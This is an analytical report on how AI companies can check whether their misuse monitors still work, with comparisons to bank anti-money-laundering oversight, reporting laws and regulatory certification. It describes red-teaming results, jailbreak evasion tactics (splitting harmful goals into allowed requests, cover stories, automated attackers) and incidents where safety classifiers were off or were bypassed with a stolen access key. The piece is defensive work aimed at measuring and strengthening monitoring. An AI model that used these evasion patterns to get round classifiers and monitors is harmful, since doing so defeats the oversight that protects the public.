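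Companies worry about competition law because regulators are suspicious of rivals who exchange information, and especially of rivals who agree not to serve somebody. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission addressed the first concern for cybersecurity by stating that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. AI companies can stay close to that model by exchanging facts about attacks, leaving out prices and product plans, and deciding separately what to do about each user. The Forum's list of permitted uses partly serves the same purpose.

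Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. A company that shares a jailbreak reveals a weakness in its model, and one that spends heavily on investigations gives competitors the results free. A neutral body can hide who contributed what, and it can require members to contribute if they want to receive information. The Frontier Model Forum also wants lawmakers to ensure that sharing information doesn't trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. The argument is sound, although the Forum represents companies that would prefer fewer duties. But a company might also share a serious incident with its peers and treat that as a substitute for reporting it. The law could prevent both problems by making the duty to report depend on the incident, not on whether the company has shared it.

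Mistakes about named customers do the most harm to individuals. If Anthropic had sent every ban to five competitors and all five had acted on it, the users behind the 1,700 bans it later reversed could have lost access to six services, and a successful appeal to Anthropic would have restored only one. Shared lists can also make weak evidence look strong. If company B lists a user only because company A did, company C will see two warnings based on one company's evidence.

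In Singapore, a bank shouldn't end its relationship with a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, including a watchlist entry, according to The Edge Singapore. The bank has to make its own assessment of the customer. AI companies would need the same rule, along with an expiry date for each entry, a record of who made it first, and a way to send corrections to everyone who received it. Banks must keep their SARs secret, but no general law forbids an AI company to tell users that it has listed them, so AI companies could offer an appeal that banks can't.

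Offenders also read what institutions publish. If a bank announced that it looks for cash deposits above $9,000 over five days, launderers would deposit $8,900. But a typology can describe the behaviour without giving the threshold, and companies can keep the exact signs for a restricted version. Many offenders know their methods in more detail than any report gives, but they learn from the report that a method has been noticed. Some will then change it, so the published description goes out of date sooner. Publishing is still usually the better choice for a method that is already widespread, because institutions that have never heard of it gain more than the criminals who use it. For a rare and very dangerous technique, such as a reliable way around a biology classifier, a private channel is safer.

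### Should the law require AI companies to report?

Voluntary sharing depends on companies wanting to take part, so some lawyers have looked for stronger legal arrangements. In a 2025 article for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, de Mello Barreto compares two American legal models.

The first is the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find but does not require them to search for it. That limit matters because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government forced a company to search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent, and a defendant could challenge the evidence. Courts have upheld the reporting law for this reason, with one appeals court writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A similar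 law for AI misuse could give the authorities a central collection of incidents and help them warn other developers, without ordering anyone to monitor users.

De Mello Barreto also identifies the main weakness of this approach, which is that a company that has to report only what it finds may decide not to look. Suppose one company runs a sensitive detector and finds 1,000 serious cases, and a competitor of the same size runs none. The first has to prepare 1,000 reports and answer questions about every case it handled badly, while the second reports nothing and appears safer. Companies could even make monitoring impossible by running models on users' own devices or using encryption that lets a model process text the company can't read. Meta already can't detect abuse images in encrypted WhatsApp messages, though it reports those it finds on public Facebook pages.

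The second model, the Bank Secrecy Act, deals with part of this problem by requiring banks to keep records. An AI version might require companies to record attempts to get help with a few kinds of catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon, and require the government to go through a legal process to see those records. A company then couldn't avoid its duties by choosing not to look for such attempts.

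The Supreme Court approved the bank rules in 1974, but courts have since become more protective of digital records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history, even though a phone company holds it. Later courts have considered how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid producing them. De Mello Barreto thinks conversations with AI raise concerns on all three counts, though the third concern is the weakest for now because people choose what to type. Blanket record-keeping might therefore be unconstitutional. De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that could help a narrower law survive, including automatic deletion, a ban on bulk transfer of conversations that no detector has flagged, independent oversight, and a right to sue over misuse of the data.

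The bank cases in earlier sections support the warning about companies that avoid looking, but they cast doubt on the proposed remedy. U.S. Bank and TD Bank both had a legal duty to monitor as well as to report, and both still found ways to monitor less. A duty to keep records would at least preserve evidence for a later search, which is the method investigators used to establish what the two banks had missed.

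Several reporting duties now apply to AI companies, or soon will:

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Apparent abuse material that it becomes aware of | As soon as reasonably possible |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm, or an injury caused by loss of control over a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
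| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Serious safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Suspected crimes that threaten somebody's life or safety | Promptly |

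The last of these comes closest to a SAR, because it concerns suspicion about a person. But it applies to hosting services, which store material for their users, and it isn't clear that a chatbot always counts as one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a 72-hour reporting deadline, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Most of these duties begin only after something has gone badly wrong. A company that discovers a new way to run romance scams with an AI agent, or a new jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone, generally doesn't have to report it. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing works better for such early warnings, because a broad duty to report would bury serious reports under minor ones. The large number of defensive SARs that banks file suggests this fear is justified.

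A narrower duty might prevent much of the flood of reports. Lawmakers could require large AI companies to describe each new method of serious misuse once, without naming users, to a central body that could warn the others, as FinCEN does with its alerts. If ten thousand scammers used the same method, a company would report it only once. Companies could still avoid the duty by not looking for new methods, so the central body would need to compare their reports. If five companies described a method and a sixth of similar size never did, the body could ask the sixth to search for it.

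## How can anyone show that a monitor still works?

If a company reports no new methods of misuse, there may be none, or its monitor may be missing them. The alerts look the same either way. The company can't count cases it doesn't know about, so it has to estimate the number missed from evidence other than its alerts.

### Figures that don't settle the question

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, in the first half of 2026, about three times the 5,005 in the previous six months. Software that matches known images produced 12,614 of the reports, and a classifier for uncatalogued images produced 2,018. The rise could mean that more people uploaded such material, that Anthropic gained users or that its detectors improved. None of these figures includes images that both tools missed. A count of banned accounts has the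 same weakness, and it can also rise because the company has become stricter.

Test scores are harder to dismiss, but they cover only misuse that the company already recognises as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports that the model's cyber classifiers "fully saturate" a test of recall. They flagged so many of the harmful examples that the test can no longer measure an improvement. The test is still worth running, since a sudden drop in the score would reveal a fault. But a detector could keep a perfect score for a year while offenders moved to methods that the test doesn't contain. Mariaccia and colleagues call their benchmark results a snapshot in time, and they could not run the benchmark on the large AI companies' in-house monitors.

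### Reading a random sample

The most direct check is to read conversations that raised no alert, chosen at random. If a share *p* of them is misuse, the chance of reading *n* and finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of misuse that a clean sample leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged conversations involves misuse. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

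In the staffing example, the service handled 10 million conversations a day and its detector caught 95 harmful ones. At that scale, one missed case in every 1,000 conversations would be 10,000 a day, so 3,000 clean reviews are compatible with a recall below 1%.

To show that it misses fewer than one conversation in a million, the company would need to review about three million conversations and find nothing harmful. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 500,000 hours, or about ten months for all 210 reviewers in the example, leaving nobody to read the alerts. This would show only that the company misses fewer than ten cases a day and that its recall is above 90%. If the reviewers found one harmful case, the upper limit would rise to 4.7/*n*, and they would have to read 4.7 million conversations to reach the same conclusion.

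The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse whenever they read it. If they recognise only 70% of it, the limit becomes 3/(0.7*n*), or about 4.3/*n*. The volunteers who searched for tools in cluttered images missed 30% of them when one image in a hundred contained a tool, and misuse in this sample would be thousands of times rarer. A language model could read three million conversations quickly, but then the estimate would depend on how much misuse the model misses.

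Random samples work much better for common kinds of misuse. In the first example of a detector, 200 harmful conversations a day were hidden among 990,000 unflagged ones. A sample of 50,000 would contain about ten of them. If reviewers found ten, the company would estimate 198 missed cases, with a 95% range of roughly 95 to 365. A random sample can also turn up a harm that isn't on the list, provided reviewers may report anything that worries them. The company should sample whole accounts as well as single conversations, because an attack split into small tasks may look harmless in each conversation.

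### Just below the threshold

Many missed cases probably score higher than ordinary conversations, so reviewers will find more of them among conversations that scored just below the alert threshold. U.S. Bank did this kind of testing for five years and stopped when the results showed that it needed to review more alerts.

Suppose 20,000 conversations scored just below an AI company's threshold last month. Reviewers read 500 of them, chosen at random, and find 5 cases of misuse. At that rate, the monitor missed about 200 cases among the 20,000. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 65 to 465 cases. One reviewer could read the 500 conversations in about ten days.

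If about 1% of the team's ordinary alerts also turn out to be real misuse, then conversations just below the threshold are as likely to be misuse as the ones the team already reads, and the team has no good reason to keep the threshold where it is.

The estimate of 200 missed cases does not cover conversations that scored far lower. Suppose there were another 10 million of those, and the reviewers also read 500 of them without finding any misuse. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6%, or 60,000 missed cases. A new attack that the detector scores as almost certainly harmless would be in this lower-scoring group. A company that publishes such an estimate should therefore state the range of scores it covers.

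### Planted cases

Because misuse is rare, a company can test its monitor by planting cases of it. Testers send harmful requests through the real product, from accounts that look ordinary, and count how many produce an alert that a reviewer recognises as misuse. If the monitor catches all 300 of 300 requests, its miss rate is probably below 1%. Every planted case is misuse, so this test gives a tighter limit than three million random reviews could, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

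But the limit applies only to misuse that resembles the planted cases. If the testers wrote thirty versions each of ten ideas, the result is closer to catching ten cases out of ten, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. If they spread the 300 cases over the 56 cells of the coverage map described earlier, each cell gets about five, and catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45% in that cell.

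Planted cases also go out of date. In the earlier example of a declining monitor, testers who planted only the old method would have measured 98% recall when the real figure was 80.6%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests for its GPT-6 Astra model, which rerun jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. These tests are useful for checking that an old weakness has not come back, but they can't reveal a new one. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concludes from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Replaying one incident provides even weaker evidence than regression tests, because safeguards that catch it could still miss 95% of similar cases.

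The testers should therefore keep adding cases from recent tips, shared jailbreaks and confirmed misuse, and hide some of them from the engineers who train the detector. OpenAI did something similar when it tested how well Astra itself resists jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker model that the company had not used to generate training data.

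### Searching old records

Banks usually do look-backs because an authority requires them. An AI company could do one whenever it learns of a new misuse method, by searching the last six months of traffic with its improved detector. Each case it finds is a confirmed miss, and the dates of the cases show how long the method went unnoticed.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a very large look-back by Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the monitor produced no alerts from these platforms, however people used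 them.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate attack exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmful or harmless research. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

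This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 would have missed, and The Next Web gives no figure for that. Anthropic could measure it by inserting known harmful messages into a copy of the transcripts. The attack exercises also deserved more attention. If 30 of the 378 transcripts are read and all are clean, as many as 34 of the others could still be harmful. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that a malicious person could probably have got a job attacking its models for one of the vendors, and anyone in that job would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons. One reviewer, spending ten minutes on each transcript, could have read the remaining 348 in a little over a week.

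Anthropic concluded that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, because the failure produced no alerts. Anthropic could discover it only because the raw transcripts still existed, and with a service that retains no data, there would be nothing to search.

### Tips from outside

The contractor platforms had a second failure, which Anthropic learned about from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks.

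A competitor's disclosure of a failure can serve the same purpose as a tip. In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its model tests two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. It found similar incidents, in which a model's actions during a test had reached the real world. The earliest had gone undetected for roughly three months. No customer was misusing the model, but the incidents show how long a serious problem can last when nobody has a reason to look for it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

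Tips can also provide a rough estimate of recall. Suppose a company confirms 40 cases of misuse that it first heard about from victims, researchers or the police, then checks which of them its monitor had flagged before the tip arrived. If it had flagged 28, the monitor caught 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 83%. The company has to check the date of each flag, because investigators who act on a tip will create new flags on the same account.

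The estimate covers only harms that somebody notices. Scam victims complain when their money disappears, but a dissident may never learn that software is tracking her phone, and a failed attempt to make a toxin has no victim to report it. The evidence may also come too late to help anyone, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. The method is called capture and recapture, and it works for missed misuse if a company has two detectors. Let *A* be the number of confirmed cases that the first detector finds, *B* the number that the second finds, and *M* the number that both find. The estimated total is

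*N* = *A* × *B* ÷ *M*

Suppose the first detector finds 420 cases and the second 310, with 255 in common. The estimated total is 420 × 310 ÷ 255, or about 511. Together the detectors found 475 different cases, so they missed about 36. The first detector caught 255 of the second's 310 cases, which suggests a recall of 82%.

The formula assumes that the two detectors are independent, meaning that a case missed by one is no more likely than any other to escape the other. Suppose there were really 1,000 cases:

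| | Cases | First detector finds | Second detector finds | Both find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain requests | 400 | 360 | 280 | 252 |
| Requests with a good cover story | 600 | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 310 | 255 |

The company would see the same three totals and calculate the same 511. In fact, the detectors missed 525 cases, not 36, and the first one's recall is 42%. Both tended to miss cases with cover stories, so almost all the overlap came from the easy cases.

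The comparison of more than 350 models found that language models often share errors, so this mistake is likely if both detectors are language models reading the same text. The estimate would instead be far too high if one detector caught only jailbreaks and the other caught only plain requests, because they would have few cases in common.

Ideally, the second detector works on different evidence from the first. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* cites recent research in which attackers who kept revising their jailbreaks evaded even the strongest detectors that inspect one prompt at a time. A test of whole batches might catch some of what those detectors miss. But it flags batches rather than people, so investigators would have to identify the individual cases before comparing the two lists. Payment records or outside tips could also serve as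 the second list. In most cases the company should treat the result as a minimum, because misuse that is hard for one detector to spot tends to be hard for all of them.

### Paying experts to attack

Companies also hire people to attack their safeguards, an exercise known as red-teaming. Anthropic reports what three outside organisations achieved against Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
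|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit (an attack on a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone; four with the help of a weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions |

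A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much harder to interpret. The requests are not a random sample of what offenders will try, so the rule of three doesn't apply. Six thousand requests from one team may follow only a few lines of attack. Many more people also attack a model once it is public. If a thousand of them spend ten hours each, they will spend 135 times as many hours as Trajectory Labs did.

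In ten of the eleven sessions that Trajectory Labs reported as possible breaks, the testers made only requests that Anthropic's policy allows on their own. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. A detector that judges one request at a time can do little about the ten sessions, so the company has to rely on a monitor that connects related requests, like the one Brown and colleagues built. Attack exercises should therefore record whether the model gave a harmful answer, whether the monitor flagged the testers' accounts, and after how many requests it did so.

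Software can now do much of the attacking. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated system with participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

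This makes frequent testing much more practical. It also casts doubt on older results, because a classifier that withstood months of human attack may have had weaknesses that software could find in two days.

### What the system cards disclose

AI companies publish much of their safety testing in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The figures for harmful requests in these cards mostly don't measure how well a monitor works, though they can look as if they do.

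Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in seven languages. The model gave a harmless answer to 94.67% of them with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's own website. Anthropic left out the live classifiers and later monitoring. OpenAI likewise ran its safety and jailbreak tests on Astra without the safeguards that surround the model in use. This is reasonable, since both companies want to know how the model behaves by itself. But the results can't be combined with a detector's recall to work out how much harm gets through. If the model answers 53 of 1,000 harmful requests and a detector has 90% recall on harmful requests in general, the detector might stop 48 of the 53, or hardly any if whatever got them past the model also gets them past the detector.

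OpenAI also warns that it chose difficult conversations for its main safety tests, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. They can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers the live service gives.

In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every one of a given number of attacks, rather than how often it withstands a single attack on average. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This measure would also suit a monitor well, since a company could measure how often an offender makes 100 harmful requests before the monitor raises an alert.

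Fable 5.1's card does include tests of the live cyber classifiers, among them the recall test and the outside attacks. But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and don't cover everything around it, including monitoring after release. It recommends that companies publish false positive rates and report on each major way of offering a model instead of once per model. Anthropic's contractor platforms support the second recommendation, because the same models had working classifiers on the public service and none on the platforms. A single verdict on each model would have been wrong for either the public service or the platforms.

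A more useful disclosure would take only a few lines. The company could state how many unflagged conversations reviewers read, when they read them, which products and score ranges the conversations came from, and how many were misuse. Offenders would learn little from this as long as the company kept its thresholds and methods secret. For the most dangerous categories of harm, where publishing a high miss rate might encourage someone, the company could give the figures to outside evaluators instead.

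### Putting the evidence into an argument

No single test covers the whole monitor, so a company has to explain how its tests together show that the monitor works. In defence and other dangerous fields, engineers do this in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies two kinds of safety case to misuse. In an inability case, a company argues that the model isn't capable of serious harm. In a control case, it argues that the safeguards keep the risk acceptably low even though the model is capable of serious harm.

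Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for an imaginary AI assistant. Its argument has five main steps:

1. The assistant could raise risk above a set limit only by helping novices to cause one type of large-scale harm.
2. The developer's tests give a cautious estimate of that risk for the next month.
3. The estimate is below the limit.
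4. If it starts to approach the limit, the developer will repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month.
5. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

For the second step, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer leaves them open and adds the delay a ban would have caused. It estimates that delay from a separate exercise in which other testers try to open new accounts.

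The developer then converts time into risk. Let *Q* be the number of useful requests that a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of causing the harm after *t* days of work, then

*p* with safeguards (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards (*r*/*Q*)

In other words, safeguards don't change what a novice can eventually achieve, but they make the same progress take longer. The expected harm per year is

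*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices persist before they give up. The assistant's contribution is *R* with the assistant minus *R* in a world without it.

Suppose 50 novices a year make an attempt and each gives up after 60 days. Each day of real progress requires two more days of evading safeguards, so each novice makes only 20 days of progress.

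| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.10% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.60% | 0.30 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.01 successes a year, or one in a hundred years. Without them, it would add 0.26, or about one every four years. These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend heavily on expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Still, building such a model requires the developer to state which guesses matter.

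Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month limit for repairs arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. In the simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices need a long time to finish what they have started. Many kinds of misuse are much faster. Someone can produce a batch of fraudulent letters in an afternoon, and a repair a month later would not help the people who received them. The researchers leave fast harms as an open problem, so their approach suits biological weapons far better than fraud.

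Anthropic's contractor platforms also expose a weakness in the fifth step. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, an internal setting switched off the classifiers on these platforms for eleven months. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, that did not consider the contractor platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. A safety case needs direct evidence that each safeguard is running. One planted case per platform per day would have exposed this gap almost immediately.

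*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, describes a simpler procedure that could produce such a document. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. The list should include the measures that keep safeguards effective over time. For a monitor, the statement of what it must achieve should include a number, such as the highest acceptable miss rate for each harm category, because no test can show that a promise to "detect misuse effectively" has been broken.

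### Are the testers as good as the offenders?

The risk estimate depends on how long the testers need, so the argument fails if future offenders are faster than the testers. In the example, suppose offenders spend one extra day on evasion for each day of progress, instead of the two that the testers needed. They then make 30 days of progress in their 60 days. If the chance of success after 30 days is 0.2%, the expected number of successes doubles to 0.10 a year, and the assistant's contribution rises sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.06.

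To guard against this danger, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, drops those who do much worse than the others and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. The testers know at least as much about the safeguards as an offender would, and they may attempt the requests in any order, while a real offender needs particular answers at particular times. All of this makes the testers appear more capable than an average novice.

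But one skilled person may matter more than the average offender, because that person can find and publish a jailbreak that thousands of novices can then use. To address this, the researchers would keep testing after release and let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as novices could. This helps only once a jailbreak is public or for sale, and a small group may share one privately for months. The safety case is also limited to novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It therefore offers no protection against states, although Anthropic's published cases include suspected state espionage.

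The strongest reason for doubt is Anthropic's automated attacker, which in 2026 equalled or beat the best human entry every time. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, it was reasonable to treat well-paid human experts as better than any novice. If novices can obtain similar software, human testers no longer give a cautious estimate. A company can add its own best automated attacker to the tests, but this won't cover everything offenders do, such as buying stolen accounts. Even with its new system, Anthropic accepts that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

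A company can at least check the assumption against confirmed misuse. Every three months, it could list the new methods found in confirmed cases and count how many its testers had already used. If they had used 18 out of 20, the testers are probably a good guide. If they had used 6, the company should change its testers and raise its estimate of the risk in the meantime. The check somewhat overstates how good a guide the testers are, because the list leaves out methods that nobody has detected.

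### Expiry dates

AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case as something that developers must keep revising as threats and models change. In practice people tend to revise a document when they have time. An expiry date on each piece of evidence would give them a deadline. These are reasonable starting points:

| Evidence | Lasts for | Expires early if |
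|---|---|---|
| A check that each product's traffic reaches its detectors | One day (automated) | Anyone changes the product or its settings |
| Planted cases | One month | The detector changes, or a new method appears |
| Below-threshold sample | One month | The threshold or detector changes |
| Random sample | Three months | A new product or group of users arrives |
| Comparison of two detectors | Three months | Either detector changes |
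| Expert and automated attacks | Three months | The company releases a new model, or a serious jailbreak becomes public |

A look-back covers a fixed period in the past, so it doesn't need the same kind of expiry date. But the company should repeat the search when it learns of a method the first search could not have found.

The exact periods are a matter of judgement, but a year would be too long. In the studies described earlier, the unchanged jailbreak detector and malware classifier both missed far more cases within a year. Periods should be shorter for harms where a single miss could be catastrophic than for minor fraud.

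An expiry date is useless unless something happens when it passes, so the company should decide in advance what it will do if a test is late, such as lowering the detector's threshold, sending more requests to weaker models or limiting access to the product. The staff responsible for the test should not be able to extend the date.

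## Who should check the monitor, and have such checks worked for banks?

Someone outside the testing team has to enforce those expiry dates. In a large US bank, up to five groups check the transaction monitoring system. Each sees a different part of it and has reasons to keep quiet about what it finds.

| Who checks | What they can see | Why they might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the system | Everything, including dropped alerts and rejected proposals | Every gap they report adds to their own work |
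| A separate validation team | The design, data and test results of each model on the bank's list | Their criticism delays colleagues' projects |
| Internal audit, which reports to the board | Records from any department, usually a sample | They may have missed the same problem last year |
| Government examiners | Any record they know to ask for, and the practices of rival banks | A late discovery raises questions about earlier examinations |
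| An outside monitor, after a serious failure | Almost everything, for several years | The bank pays the monitor, whose next client may also be a bank |

In US settlements, a government agency usually chooses the monitor from candidates the bank proposes, although people often call this person a "court-appointed monitor".

The five groups often rely on the same documents, so one error can mislead them all. If each group independently had a 70% chance of finding a serious gap, all five would miss it only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), but shared errors make that more likely. TD Bank's internal assessments wrongly described its ACH transfers as covered, and a validator, auditor or examiner who trusted those assessments had no reason to look further. U.S. Bank weakened one of its checks by letting the manager of its monitoring system validate that system.

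Examiners eventually exposed both banks, but by then U.S. Bank had been limiting its alerts for about ten years, and TD Bank's software had been running for about fifteen. Court records are a biased sample, because the public never hears about a gap that a validator finds and the bank quickly fixes. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often the checks work.

Examiners also depend on the bank's honesty. In July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the 2016 Panama Papers leak. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) points out that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour, not for the underlying conduct.

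A penalty does not always fix the problem either. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, although the firm had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier FinCEN penalty. Two months later, Bank of America received a $1.2 billion fine for failures to control illicit finance (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*).

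Outsiders can rarely judge whether monitors brought in after a failure do any good. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012, after admitting that it had let drug cartels launder money. A judge later ordered the release of an edited version of the monitor's report, but a federal appeals court reversed the order in 2017.

### A signature every year

New York tried to make it harder for senior people to stay ignorant about monitoring. Its Part 504 rule took effect in 2017 and covers state-chartered banks, the New York branches of foreign banks, and some money transfer businesses. Every April, the board or a senior officer must review the relevant documents, take the steps needed to confirm that the institution's monitoring programme complies with the rule, and then certify that it does.

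Part 504 is unusually specific about what the programme must include. The institution must identify every source of relevant data and check that the data reach the monitoring system complete and accurate. It must also test the system from end to end, before and after launch, including how it codes transactions and whether its scenarios work as intended. TD Bank failed on nearly the same points, but the rule didn't apply to TD Bank or U.S. Bank because both hold national charters.

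New York's tougher first draft, from December 2015, would have made compliance officers liable to criminal penalties for false certifications. It would also have barred institutions from changing their programmes to make up for a lack of staff to review alerts. This second provision would have explicitly prohibited U.S. Bank's caps. After banks objected, the regulator dropped both provisions. The final rule instead requires an institution that finds a serious weakness to document it and how it plans to fix it.

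Dropping the criminal penalties was probably sensible, since a compliance officer who risks prison for an honest mistake may refuse the job or avoid learning about problems. Dropping the ban on fitting the programme to the available staff is harder to defend.

A signed certification doesn't prove that a monitor works. In 2022 New York fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly because it had certified compliance for 2019 while relying on a manual monitoring system inadequate for its size. But the certification gave the regulator a specific false statement to act on. An AI company could easily have a named executive sign its coverage map each year, including the empty cells, so that the executive would at least ask why those cells have no surveillance.

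### What US regulators withdrew in April 2026

For fifteen years, American banks checked their models against guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7. A 2021 statement explained how it applied to systems against money laundering. On 17 April 2026 the regulators rescinded both and issued a shorter replacement. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the old and new texts:

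| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Almost any method that turns data into estimates | Complex statistical, economic or financial models; simple arithmetic, purely rule-based software and generative or agentic AI are outside it |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice, including pay that rewards critical reviews | Enough independence to stay objective |
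| The board's part | Approve the policies and review them every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Models bought from a vendor | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | Understand the model and monitor its results |

The old guidance was never formally binding, but examiners tied it to their expectations, so banks treated it much like a rule. Its replacement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, and the Bank Secrecy Act still requires independent testing of the whole programme.

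The narrower scope matters a great deal for transaction monitoring because it may exempt whole sets of scenarios. The 2021 statement had already exempted simple tools that flag transactions on a single factor. Under the new definition, U.S. Bank's Security Blanket would probably still count as a model because it scored how unusual each payment was. A scenario that flags cash deposits above a fixed amount probably wouldn't, unless the bank had used statistics to set the amount. TD Bank's worst failures were in its scenarios and the data that fed them.

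There is a good argument for dropping the annual review. A year is too long to wait between reviews of a jailbreak detector, and may be needlessly short for an unchanged rule about cash. If every small change triggers months of validation, staff will also make fewer changes, and the system has to change to keep up with criminals. The new guidance lets a bank concentrate on the models that matter most, and classes models that help meet legal requirements as riskier than others. Most statistical monitoring models should therefore still get close attention.

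But the regulators removed the fixed interval between validations without replacing it with another trigger, such as a change in a product, a data feed or the customer base. A bank under cost pressure can now postpone validation indefinitely, and an examiner who objects can't cite the guidance.

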